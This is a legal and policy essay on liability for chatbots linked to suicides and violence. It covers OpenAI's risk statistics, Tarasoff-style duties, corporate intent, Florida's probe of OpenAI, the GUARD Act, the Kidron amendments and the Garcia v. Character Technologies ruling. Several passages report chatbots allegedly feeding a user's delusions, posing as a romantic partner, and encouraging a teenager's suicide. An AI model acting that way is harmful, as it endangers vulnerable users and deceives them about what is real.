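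If Gavalas had lived in Europe, a regulator would have had trouble using Article 5(1)(b), which is built around lasting characteristics. Gavalas was an adult, and neither a divorce nor a belief that a chatbot loves you is a disability. The regulator could argue that he had developed a psychosis, and that a serious mental illness is a disability. But it would then have to show that Gemini exploited a vulnerability due to the illness, while the family alleges that the conversations caused the delusions.

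### How many users are at risk

The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show certain signs in a given week. The last column applies these percentages to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI had recently reported.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
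|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows together would count some people more than once. The figures are estimates of rare events, and OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can alter them a lot. Its detection system produces false positives and misses some real cases. The figures date from October 2025, and the company has replaced its models since.

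These figures also describe users' messages, not the chatbot's effect on users. Many of those 1.2 million people would have had suicidal thoughts without ChatGPT, and some may have opened it to look for help. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent, but it did not give the starting rate. On a set of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations of this kind, OpenAI's automated grading rated the updated model 91 per cent compliant with the behaviour the company wanted, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. Clinicians who graded replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so a score of 91 per cent depends quite heavily on whose judgment the grading follows.

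### Why an average hides them

A developer might test whether its model is dangerous by recruiting a large sample of adults, having half of them talk to the model, and comparing their answers with those of the other half. This ordinary persuasion experiment is a sensible way to measure the effect on a typical person, but it can almost completely miss a serious effect on a small group.

Suppose a conversation with the model makes 0.1 per cent of users 10 percentage points more likely to agree to something harmful and has no effect on anyone else. The average shift is 0.001 × 10, or 0.01 percentage points. A study of 2,000 people would include about two of the affected users, and the half that talks to the model would include about one. There is a 37 per cent chance that this half would include none.

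Even when the study does include a vulnerable listener, nobody will notice. The researchers are looking for an average shift of 0.01 percentage points. If about half of the participants would agree anyway, chance alone will typically move the difference between two groups of 1,000 by more than 2 percentage points, over 200 times as much. To have the customary 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift, they would need about 390 million people in each group.

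If researchers could recruit only the affected users, they would need about 390 people in each group. The effect would be 1,000 times larger, and the required sample shrinks with the square of the effect, so the study could be a million times smaller.

On a platform with 100 million users, 100,000 people would be affected and about 10,000 more of them would agree to something harmful, even though the average looks trivial. A report that the model "shifted opinion by 0.01 points" would be accurate, but its readers would have no reason to suspect this harm.

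Recruiting vulnerable people for a study is difficult, even apart from the ethics of exposing people in crisis to a risky model. A questionnaire at the start would identify people with a diagnosis but miss someone who becomes deluded in the fifth week of use, and a ten-minute experiment would end too soon to observe the change. A developer can run conversations of any length with simulated users, but those tests cannot measure the effect on real people. A developer that measures average effects should at least report results separately for the people it has most reason to worry about, and examine the largest individual shifts as well as the mean.

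### When a provider is on notice

A company can learn from an experiment that some of its users are at risk, but its liability for a particular death is more likely to depend on whether it knew, or should have known, that the user who died was at risk.

Gavalas's messages about self-harm and violence allegedly set off 38 "sensitive query" flags inside Google over five weeks (Lior, 2026, *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*). The family says Google never restricted the account. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told O'Brien it was unclear whether human reviewers had ever seen the most alarming conversations.

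A company can "know" in several ways that a user is in danger. The user may have told the model. A classifier, software that sorts messages by type, may have flagged the message. An employee may have read it. Or managers may know only that, among hundreds of millions of users, some must be in danger. A court would readily treat what an employee read as the company's knowledge. The general statistic doesn't identify any one person, though it could support a claim that the company should have built better safeguards. Most of the argument will be about messages that a classifier flagged but no person read.

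A classifier's flag may be only weak evidence that a user is at risk. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users are at risk, which matches OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent. If a classifier catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it flags 1,350 people who are at risk and 9,985 who are not. Only about 12 per cent of the flagged users are at risk. OpenAI makes the same point with rare diseases, where even a very accurate test may pick out more healthy people than sick ones.

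Thirty-eight flags on one account ought to count as much stronger evidence than one flag, but not 38 times stronger, because a classifier that mistakes a thriller writer's dialogue for a threat will probably repeat the mistake every day the writer works on the book. Google makes a similar argument when it claims that Gavalas was engaged in role play. The best response to repeated flags is to have someone read the conversation. A person who saw the knives Gavalas reportedly photographed, and the video of him crying, could probably have told that he wasn't writing a novel.

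Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* also points out that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. This is a reasonable defence to the charge that the system did nothing. But it also makes it harder to argue that Google had no warning, because something in the system had evidently responded to signs of danger many times while the rest of the conversation carried on.

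No trial has settled any of these points. In May 2026 Google asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), Google argued that the claims are really about the chatbot's output, not its design.

### A therapist's duty to protect

Even if a company knows that a user is in danger, it may have no obligation to act. American law does not generally require people to rescue strangers or to control what others do. The main exception that lawyers want to apply to AI comes from psychotherapy.

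In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists who determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. According to Lior, 29 states now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 more allow therapists to breach confidentiality but do not require them to, and four have no such rule.

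Lior thinks courts could extend a narrow version of this duty to AI companies. These companies have special knowledge of what their users are planning, and most already run systems that look for it. They also owe users less confidentiality than a therapist owes a patient. Lior acknowledges that this last argument is slightly uncomfortable, because it treats weak privacy protection as a reason for disclosing more.

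She also sets out the difficulties. Even trained clinicians are poor at predicting violence, and content moderators lack their training. Unlike Poddar, many users who write about violence have no named target. A therapist has perhaps dozens of patients, whereas a chatbot company would be monitoring millions of people and might pass what it found to the police. A company that is liable for what it knows may also choose to learn less about its users, though Lior expects that courts would not let it benefit from deliberately avoiding that knowledge.

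In June 2025, OpenAI banned an 18-year-old in British Columbia after its systems flagged her account. Staff discussed telling the police but decided against it, because the company's threshold for doing so was an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. She opened a second account, and in February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and then herself. The threshold has the same weakness as the imminence requirement in American incitement law. But anyone who proposes a lower one, knowing how this case ended, also has to count the people who write disturbing things and never hurt anyone, some of whom the police would visit.

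In a shorter article, *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior proposes that the duty should arise only when an automated system has flagged a user and humans have reviewed the case. This rule would cover Tumbler Ridge, but it might not cover Gavalas if nobody at Google ever read his conversations. It would also reward a company for employing fewer reviewers. The phrase "should have determined" in the *Tarasoff* ruling would handle this better, because a court could ask whether 38 flags in five weeks should have prompted somebody to look.

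The comparison with therapy also fails because the AI system the user confided in in the Gavalas case was allegedly the source of the plan, whereas Poddar's therapist was not accused of encouraging him. A company in that position can make its own system stop, which is much simpler than calling the police. The system can end the romance, or tell the user plainly that there are no federal agents outside, without disclosing anything to a third party.

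### Protecting some adults without restricting all of them

Many people will object that this designs a general tool around its most fragile users. If 0.15 per cent of people show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the other 99.85 per cent include nurses, novelists, philosophy students and terminally ill people who want to discuss death frankly. A chatbot that produces a helpline number whenever somebody mentions dying treats them all as if they were at risk. This response may also fail the people it is meant to help, because a lonely man who gets the same script three times may stop mentioning how he feels. It is also somewhat insulting to assume that adults cannot be trusted with a dark conversation, and the principle behind *Kennedy*, that a responsible adult's choices are his own, is worth keeping.

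The objection is persuasive against rules that restrict everyone equally, but weaker against protection that depends on signs in the conversation. When a bar stops serving someone who is too drunk to stand, the other customers do not usually feel patronised. Criminal law works in a similar way when it judges a speaker by what he knew about his listener. A model could discuss the ethics of suicide at length with a student and respond differently to someone who says he has chosen a date.

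The changes the Gavalas family wants show that such measures can have mixed effects. IBTimes UK reports that the family has asked the court to require automatic shutdowns when Gemini flags self-harm content, human review of crisis-level conversations, and a ban on romantic "soulmate" framing. The ban would apply even to adults who enjoy romantic role play and know that it is role play. The shutdowns would depend on signs of danger, but in the example above they would cut off about seven people who were in no danger for every one who was, and would leave that person alone at a bad moment. Human review is slower and more intrusive, but a reviewer can at least tell who is in danger and who isn't.

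Relying on signs has drawbacks. It requires a person or software to monitor private conversations. A user who says he is writing a novel may be lying, and one who gives no sign will get no protection. The signs may also come too late, after weeks of conversation have made the user dependent on the system that is supposed to detect them.

Some protections inconvenience ordinary users so little that a developer does not need to wait for signs that a user is vulnerable. For example, the model can tell the truth when a user sincerely asks whether the conversation is role play. The answer interrupts a novelist's story for only a few seconds. According to the complaint, Gavalas asked that question in August, more than a month before he died.

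## Whose intention or recklessness counts when a chatbot speaks

If a chatbot tells a suicidal woman that her family would cope without her, an English jury could easily find those words capable of encouraging suicide, but the prosecutor would also have to identify someone who intended them to. A court would not recognise the chatbot as having a mind. The developer trained the chatbot but did not choose the sentence, and probably nobody at the company has read it.

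In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap". He thought the makers of machines that learn might have too little control over the machines' later behaviour to be fairly blamed for it.

Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, described the same gap in an article for the *Daily Telegraph* in January 2024. He had tried Character.AI, where users design chatbots for other people to talk to. One chatbot, presented as a senior figure in Islamic State, praised the group and tried to recruit him. Hall pointed out that only humans can commit terrorism offences, and that it is hard to identify a person who is legally responsible for text a chatbot generated.

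His example is easier than most, because somebody had designed the character. A man who sets up a chatbot to recruit terrorists, or to drive a former girlfriend to suicide, has the intention the law requires and uses software as a tool. Police may struggle to find him, but existing law already covers what he did. In a 2025 report, Hall recommended that the government consider an offence of making or possessing a computer program designed to stir up racial or religious hatred. The offence would cover the malicious designer, but not a company whose general-purpose chatbot produces the same words by accident.

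### A company that knows its failure rate

Consider an invented company that is about to release a new model. It runs 50,000 simulated chats with users at risk of self-harm and finds 10 in which the model encourages it, or 1 in 5,000. Its engineers could fix the problem in two months. The managers read the result and release the model anyway. In the first month, real users at risk have a million chats with it, so if the test rate holds, the model encourages self-harm in about 200 of them. (Ten failures is a small number, and the true rate could plausibly be half as high or nearly twice as high.)

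The managers could be almost sure that some chats would go wrong, although nobody at the company wanted this to happen or could have said which ones. If encouragement occurs in 1 in 5,000 chats, the chance that 50,000 real chats would all be free of it is 0.9998 to the power of 50,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

English law sometimes lets a jury infer intention from that degree of certainty. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a man threw his baby son in a rage, and the child died. The House of Lords held that a jury in such a case may find intention only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised it. A prosecutor could use the same reasoning to argue that the managers intended to encourage self-harm.

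A court would probably resist treating this statistical certainty as intention. The builders of a long railway tunnel may be almost certain that a worker will die, but nobody accuses them of murder. In *Woollin*, the question was how certain it was that one throw would badly injure one child. The company can be certain only that encouragement will occur somewhere among thousands of chats, and it remains very unlikely in any one of them. The managers would therefore probably not be guilty of the English self-harm offence, even though they knew the overall figure.

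Recklessness describes the people who released the model better than intention does, but it depends on whether the risk was unjustified, which the new model's failure rate alone can't settle. If the old model encouraged self-harm in 1 of 1,000 chats, keeping it for two months while the new one was fixed would mean about 2,000 harmful chats instead of 400. Releasing the new model would be safer, and it would be perverse to convict anyone for it. If the old model failed in only 1 of 50,000 chats, releasing the new one would increase the number of harmful chats from about 40 to 400. A court would also ask why the company could not have kept the old model for at-risk users.

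### The exemption for internet services

A chatbot company would probably cite section 136(3) of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Under that subsection, which is not yet in force, a provider does not encourage self-harm "by reason only of providing the internet service" that carries a message.

The rule fits Telegram, the app that delivered the messages Tyler Webb composed. A chatbot company trains the model that composes the reply, writes the model's standing instructions and decides which version to release, so a prosecutor could argue that the company is not "only" providing a service. The company could answer that the subsection refers to "a communication" without requiring a human author. The prosecutor seems to have the better argument, at least against a company that built its own model. A small business that puts another company's model on its website is closer to Telegram.

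A prosecutor who won that argument would still have to prove that the company intended to encourage self-harm, because section 136(3) concerns only whether the company did the act.

Another part of section 136 shows that Parliament had human speakers in mind. If one person arranges for "another person" to encourage someone's self-harm, the law treats the first as having encouraged it too. This covers a man who pays a friend to send cruel messages but not one who has a chatbot send them, because a chatbot is not another person. A court could still treat the chatbot's messages as his own.

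### How a company comes to have a state of mind

Like a chatbot, a company has no mind, but courts have convicted companies for more than a century. They use rules of corporate attribution, which determine whose acts and thoughts count as the company's own.

English law traditionally treated only people senior enough to be a company's "directing mind and will" as the company itself. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop advertised a reduced price for washing powder but charged a customer the full price because its manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager's failure was not Tesco's, because a branch manager was not senior enough. The rule favoured large companies, whose directors rarely make the decisions that break the law.

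Parliament widened the rule for when a company is guilty of a crime in 2023, for economic crimes such as fraud, and the 2026 Act extends the wider rule to crimes in general. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the company commits it too. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the organisation, or in deciding how to run it. The head of the team that approves new models would probably qualify, even without a seat on the board.

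The change matters if a manager has a guilty mind. It doesn't help against the invented company, because no manager there intended anyone to self-harm, so there is no manager's crime to attribute to the company. One manager must also have committed the whole offence, so the prosecutor could not combine an engineer's knowledge of the failure rate with a marketing chief's plan to attract lonely users to establish a single criminal intention.

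Corporate criminal liability is wider under American federal law. Since a US Supreme Court decision in 1909, a company can be guilty of a crime that an ordinary employee commits at work, at least partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals, an appeal court also let the jury treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what different employees knew. This works reasonably well for knowledge, which comes in pieces, but it is much harder to see how several innocent purposes could add up to a guilty one. Offences that require intention therefore remain difficult to prove against an AI company on either side of the Atlantic.

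### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is trying to find out whether existing law covers such a company. His criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting relies on the state's law on aiding and counselling crimes. But Florida's standard jury instruction on that law requires the helper to have consciously intended the crime. An OpenAI employee who had never heard of Phoenix Ikner, the person accused of the shooting, could hardly have intended it.

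Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's office seems to be looking for a person with a guilty mind. It subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on threats and on reporting crimes to the police, along with charts of its executives and senior managers on three dates and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) quotes Uthmeier as saying his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what."

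The last part of that sentence describes negligence, which does not make anyone a party to murder. Uthmeier acknowledged at the time that he was unsure whether OpenAI was criminally liable. He called the investigation "uncharted territory", according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*. Prosecutors routinely charge corporations, but they normally start with an employee's crime.

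OpenAI's defence so far concerns what ChatGPT said. Its spokesperson, Kate Waters, told NPR that the chatbot gave factual answers that were widely available on the internet and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity." Uthmeier says the chatbot gave Ikner practical advice about the attack. If Waters is right, there was no encouragement, and the question of who intended it does not arise. But a person in ChatGPT's position could still be guilty of assisting if they supplied ordinary facts knowing that the listener would use them to kill. A prosecutor would therefore want to know how clearly Ikner had revealed his plan.

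More than 200 AI messages are in evidence in Ikner's own case. A trial would test them in public, but WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* reports that the trial will not begin until June 8, 2027.

The investigation of OpenAI was still open in September. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that it had expanded to cover the killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students, because the main suspect had also used ChatGPT. Uthmeier was still asking about the company's executives: "What intentionality was there?" Florida's separate civil suit returned to state court that month, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

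Uthmeier's September 8 proposal would target the company rather than the chatbot. "A chatbot cannot be charged," he said, but the corporation that designed and trained it can (The Capitolist, *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes*, 2026). A company could be liable if it owns, controls or distributes an AI system that takes part in a crime, including if it has practical control over the system's training or safety settings. Penalties could include fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of business in the state.

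His office did not specify what a company would have to know or intend. If prosecutors had to prove intention, the new law would add little to the old one, but if they had to prove nothing about the company's state of mind, the company could be guilty over a reply it had spent years trying to prevent. Florida's legislature has some time to decide. It will not consider any bill before its regular session in March unless someone calls a special session, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*.

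### Crimes written for chatbots

Legislators elsewhere have drafted offences that name a state of mind or openly do without one.

| Proposal | What the company does | Fault element | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee SB 1493, original version | Trains an AI in a way that might encourage suicide | Knowledge | Became a study |
| US GUARD Act, 2026 substitute text | Offers the public a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors to suicide, self-injury or violence | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Proposed in the Senate |
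| Kidron amendments: content | Supplies a chatbot that produces listed content | None stated | Rejected by the Commons |
| Kidron amendments: assessment | Supplies a chatbot without a risk assessment | None stated | Rejected by the Commons |
| Kidron amendments: mitigation | Identifies a risk and releases the chatbot without taking steps against it | Awareness of the risk | Rejected by the Commons |

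#### Knowingly training a dangerous model

The Tennessee bill was originally the harshest. According to the *Research Plan* (2026) from TACIR, a research commission that advises the state's lawmakers, the first version would have made it a felony to knowingly train an AI in a way that could lead to certain harms, including the encouragement of suicide.

The hypothetical company might escape liability because the crime was in training the model, and its managers learned the failure rate only after they had trained it. They then released the model knowing that rate. They would be at greater risk if they trained the next version in the same way, because they would know about the problem beforehand.

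It is also unclear what "knowingly" would have covered. If a developer had to know that its methods would produce a model that encourages suicide, the bill would have applied to almost no one except saboteurs. If it was enough to know that training might produce such a model, every developer of a large chatbot would have been at risk of violating the bill, since they all know that their models sometimes behave badly. TACIR notes that even developers don't always know how a chatbot will respond to a given prompt.

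Legislators replaced the felony with an instruction to study the risks, and TACIR expects to present its final report to the commission in January 2027. The only chatbot bill with a binding rule that Tennessee passed this year bars chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals, and a company can obey that rule without predicting what a suicidal user will do.

#### Reckless disregard

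A substitute text of the US Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), drafted for Senator Josh Hawley, would punish the decision to make a chatbot publicly available. That is a better target, since people at a company decide whether to release a model, usually with test results available. The bill would make it a crime to offer a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or carry out violence. The bill requires violence other than homicide to be imminent, but sets no such condition for suicide.

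This fault element fits the invented managers almost exactly. They had the figure and could have waited for the fix, but they went ahead. Their best defence would be that the bill protects only minors. If they had simulated only adults, they could say they did not know how the model treated children, though a jury might well ask why they thought it would treat a 15-year-old better.

The word "solicits" in the GUARD Act raises a subtler difficulty, because solicitation requires intent, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Hansen*. If a judge read the Act that way, the prosecutor would have to prove that the chatbot itself intended a child's suicide, which would recreate the gap the offence was designed to close. A judge would more likely ask whether the chatbot's words would be solicitation if a person had typed them. Congress could avoid the argument by defining "solicits".

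The size of the penalty is also uncertain, because the maximum fine is $250,000 "per offense" and the bill does not specify whether an offence is one release, one child or one reply. If all 200 harmful chats in the example involved minors and each counted separately, the company would face fines of up to $50 million. If the release counted as a single offence, the maximum would be $250,000, which might be insignificant to a large developer. The bill's civil penalties, for matters like age checks, expressly apply to each violation separately, but its criminal provisions have no such wording.

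#### Supplying a chatbot as the crime

Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who campaigns on children's safety online, told the Lords in March that because police do not treat a chatbot as a person, a family has "no perpetrator to pursue." Her amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill would have given families someone to pursue by making it a crime to create or provide certain chatbots, with prison sentences of up to five years. The Lords approved them on March 18, according to Figueiredo (2026). Lord Clement-Jones, who supported the amendments, called them "strict offences" that would hold senior technology executives personally liable.

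Part of her clause on terrorism and violence, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, makes it an offence to supply a chatbot that "produces language promoting" terrorist offences or real-world violence. The clause does not require the company to know about the language, does not specify how often the chatbot must produce it, and has no exception for fiction. Suppliers of nearly every general-purpose chatbot would break such a law, because sooner or later a user will ask for a villain's speech that promotes violence. English judges usually presume that Parliament meant to require a guilty mind unless it clearly said otherwise, so they might have narrowed the offence. But a company should not have to rely on judges to do so when its executives could go to prison.

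The amendments, though severe, might not have made the invented company guilty over the 200 chats that encouraged adults to hurt themselves. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, a law firm's summary, explains that content encouraging suicide or self-injury counted only where the user was under 18. For adults, the list covered terrorism, violence, national security and public safety, so the company could still have been guilty over a thriller.

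If a child was at risk, the part on mitigation would fit this company best. It applies to a provider that has identified a risk and fails to "take steps to mitigate or manage" it before release. The managers in the invented case identified the risk and did nothing. But if they had added a helpline number to the bottom of the screen, they could have claimed to have taken steps, because the clause did not require the steps to work.

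The House of Commons rejected the amendments on April 14. Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister, told MPs that regulation is "a more effective and proportionate tool than the criminal law" for chatbots, and easier to apply to companies abroad. She added that the amendments would not cover image generators or AI toys. The government instead took a power to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act, and promised to report its progress to Parliament by the end of 2026. Kidron objected that enforcement under that Act had so far produced "one fine of £55,000." UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records that she asked the Lords on April 16 to insist on her version, and lost by 121 votes to 115.

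Regulation avoids sending people to prison for sentences they never saw. But it doesn't wholly avoid the question of whose state of mind counts, because the Online Safety Act's duties about illegal content depend on what counts as a crime. To decide whether a post is illegal, a provider has to consider whether its author had the necessary state of mind. For content from a bot, section 192 of the Act makes the provider consider the state of mind of whoever may be assumed to control the bot. That works when one man runs a thousand fake accounts. With a chatbot, the person in control may be the company, which did not intend to encourage anyone, so the chatbot's worst replies might not be illegal content. Ministers could solve this in the new regulations by using wording and context to define harmful replies.

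### An objective standard

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin compare AI programs to agents who work for someone else and may cause harm while doing so. They argue that because these programs have no intentions, the law should apply objective standards and stop looking for the machine's state of mind. It can treat a program as intending the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it can require the people who build and use it to take reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin add that using an AI in place of a human being should not lower anyone's duty of care.

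That last principle is the most persuasive part. If a company staffed its service with human counsellors and learned that they encouraged self-harm in 1 of 5,000 difficult conversations, few people would accept that it was free to do nothing because no director had intended the harm. It is hard to see why the company should be free to do nothing if it replaced the counsellors with software.

The words and the company's conduct can be judged separately. The words can be judged as if a person had written them to this user after reading everything the user had said. A counsellor's "It makes sense that this brings you relief" would usually pass, and Webb's demands would fail. The company can be judged by what it did about the risk. In the example, the model's 200 replies fail, but the company's own fault depends on whether a reasonable developer would have waited two months. A reasonable developer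 might not have waited if the old model was worse.

Ayres and Balkin develop their argument mainly through defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money. The argument is harder to apply in criminal law. English law punishes some people for falling below a reasonable standard, including careless drivers who kill, but the name of their offence describes what they did. An executive who approved a release after a hurried review has not encouraged suicide in the sense that Webb did, and convicting the executive of that offence would be misleading as well as harsh. An offence of releasing an unsafe system, punishable by a fine on the company, would describe the fault more accurately.

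### The incentive not to test

The managers in the example face liability under the GUARD Act partly because their staff tested the model thoroughly. A rival with an equally dangerous model might run only 1,000 simulated chats. If the model fails in 1 of every 5,000 chats, the rival has an 82 per cent chance of finding no failures. It would then release the model believing it safe, and its users would suffer just as much. Under a rule that punishes knowledge, the careful company may be convicted while the rival is not. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise every client to test less, or at least to record less.

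In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated defendants as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A company that stopped checking its chatbot's conversations after 1,000 because it feared what it would find in the next 10,000 could fall under that rule. But a prosecutor would need evidence of that fear, perhaps an email, and the rule would not cover a company that was merely complacent.

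The worry can also be overstated. After so many lawsuits, no large developer can credibly claim not to know that chatbots sometimes encourage self-harm. A jury could find that releasing a model without checking for such a well-known danger was itself reckless. A developer that does not test also cannot fix the problems it has not found, which exposes it to more lawsuits and worse publicity later. Still, a report with "1 in 5,000" on its first page is stronger evidence than general awareness of a danger, and a developer's lawyers would rather not have to explain such a report to a jury.

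Kidron's offence of supplying a chatbot without a risk assessment deals with the problem directly, because it punishes a company for failing to find out the risks. But the clause does not define an adequate assessment, so the rival's 1,000 chats might be enough. A company would need to run about 15,000 chats to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure at this rate.

The law could also reward companies for looking for faults in their own chatbots. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for businesses that find a violation through their own audits, report it promptly and correct it. A similar policy for chatbots could stop prosecutors from using a test result against a developer that disclosed it and repaired the model before release. It should not protect the managers in the invented example, who were at fault for what they did after the test and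 could have qualified for protection by waiting two months.

An objective standard would go further and judge a company on what a reasonable testing programme would have revealed. The rival would then gain nothing from stopping its tests early. It would also be liable for something it did not know, which seems acceptable if the penalty is a fine or an order to withdraw the model, but much less so if someone might go to prison.

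## Protected speech or defective product

An American court might strike down a law that made companies pay for releasing chatbots that a reasonable developer would have held back. The outcome would depend largely on whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech.

If a chatbot's replies are protected speech, anyone who sues over them must fit the claim into an exception to the First Amendment or satisfy strict scrutiny. For encouragement of violence, the obvious exception is incitement. Under that exception, a company that intended no violence, or whose user waited a month before acting, would not be liable for its chatbot's words, however careless it had been. Liability for encouraging suicide would be even more limited, because the incitement exception does not cover it. If the replies are instead the behaviour of a product, the company faces the same safety law as a carmaker that sells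 a car with bad brakes.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over her son's death. As AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* recounts, the company argued that every claim had to fail because the chatbot's words fell into no exception to free-speech protection, such as incitement or obscenity. Precedents supported this argument. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the family of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records sued the singer and his record company. A California appeal court dismissed the case because nobody had aimed the songs at causing an imminent suicide.

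Some claims fit an exception to First Amendment protection, such as defamation, but no exception specifically covers encouraging someone to die. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, argues that the First Amendment probably protects AI output but that defamation law still applies to it. In July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

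### Whose speech would it be?

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson lean towards treating AI output as protected speech in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They accept that AI programs have no constitutional rights, but point out that their creators do. A developer chooses the training data and rewards some answers over others, much as an editor decides what a newspaper will print. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo had already argued that the output is the programmers' speech.

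Salib (2024) replies that an AI developer, unlike a novelist or a video game designer, isn't trying to convey anything in particular. It builds a system that can produce almost any opinion, including many that nobody at the company has considered or would endorse. On this view, the system's outputs are no more the company's speech than a child's remarks are the parents'.

This seems right about most replies. It is less convincing where a company has deliberately trained a model to take a position, such as condemning racism. But no company is likely to say that encouraging a suicidal teenager was its message. A company that claims the words as its own also becomes easier to sue for defamation.

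Volokh and his colleagues put more weight on the rights of users, who may want to hear what a chatbot produces or use it to create their own speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. By the same reasoning, a state that stopped chatbots from criticising its governor would violate readers' rights, whoever or whatever composed the criticism. Sunstein (2024) similarly thinks, in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, that restrictions on AI can raise serious constitutional problems when they affect human speakers or listeners.

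Salib answers that courts protect things that help people speak and listen, such as loudspeakers, but less strictly than speech itself. The government would still need a good reason to interfere with a chatbot, though a safety rule would be more likely to survive in court. The company's appeal to listeners' rights is also uncomfortable in a case like Garcia's, where the listener is dead.

Salib argues that AI output is not protected speech because nobody with rights has communicated it. An AI has no rights, its creator did not intend the particular words, and a user who asks a question did not write the answer. Volokh and his colleagues can reply that listeners' rights do not depend on there being a speaker.

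If listeners' rights are enough to protect an AI system's words, but the incitement exception still requires a speaker who intends harm, a company could never be held liable for encouragement that its system produced by accident. Judges developed that requirement for human agitators, and applying it here is hard to defend as a balance between speech and safety.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

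The first important ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), came from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. It sets out the facts Garcia alleged. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mainly to chatbots playing *Game of Thrones* characters, and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them, Daenerys Targaryen. He grew withdrawn and quit the basketball team. A therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media.

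His parents confiscated his phone on February 23, 2024. Five days later he found it and promised the Daenerys chatbot that he would come home to her. "What if I told you I could come home right now?" he asked. It replied, "please do my sweet king." He took his own life moments later.

Garcia didn't have to prove that somebody meant "come home" as encouragement to die, as a prosecutor would have, because she sued over the app's design as well as its words. She complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human habits, such as showing typing dots and saying "Uhm".

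The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. In May 2025 she allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but it still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared the output to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining what made them alike. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

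Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett had asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to decide which posts those are. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the AI's decisions in that example than like a person's message.

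She noted that courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products, but held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." She also let the negligence claim proceed, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the companies could control. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

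Conway did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected. She also did not decide whether the app was defective, whether it had caused Sewell's death, or how strictly a court should review the claims if the output turned out to be speech.

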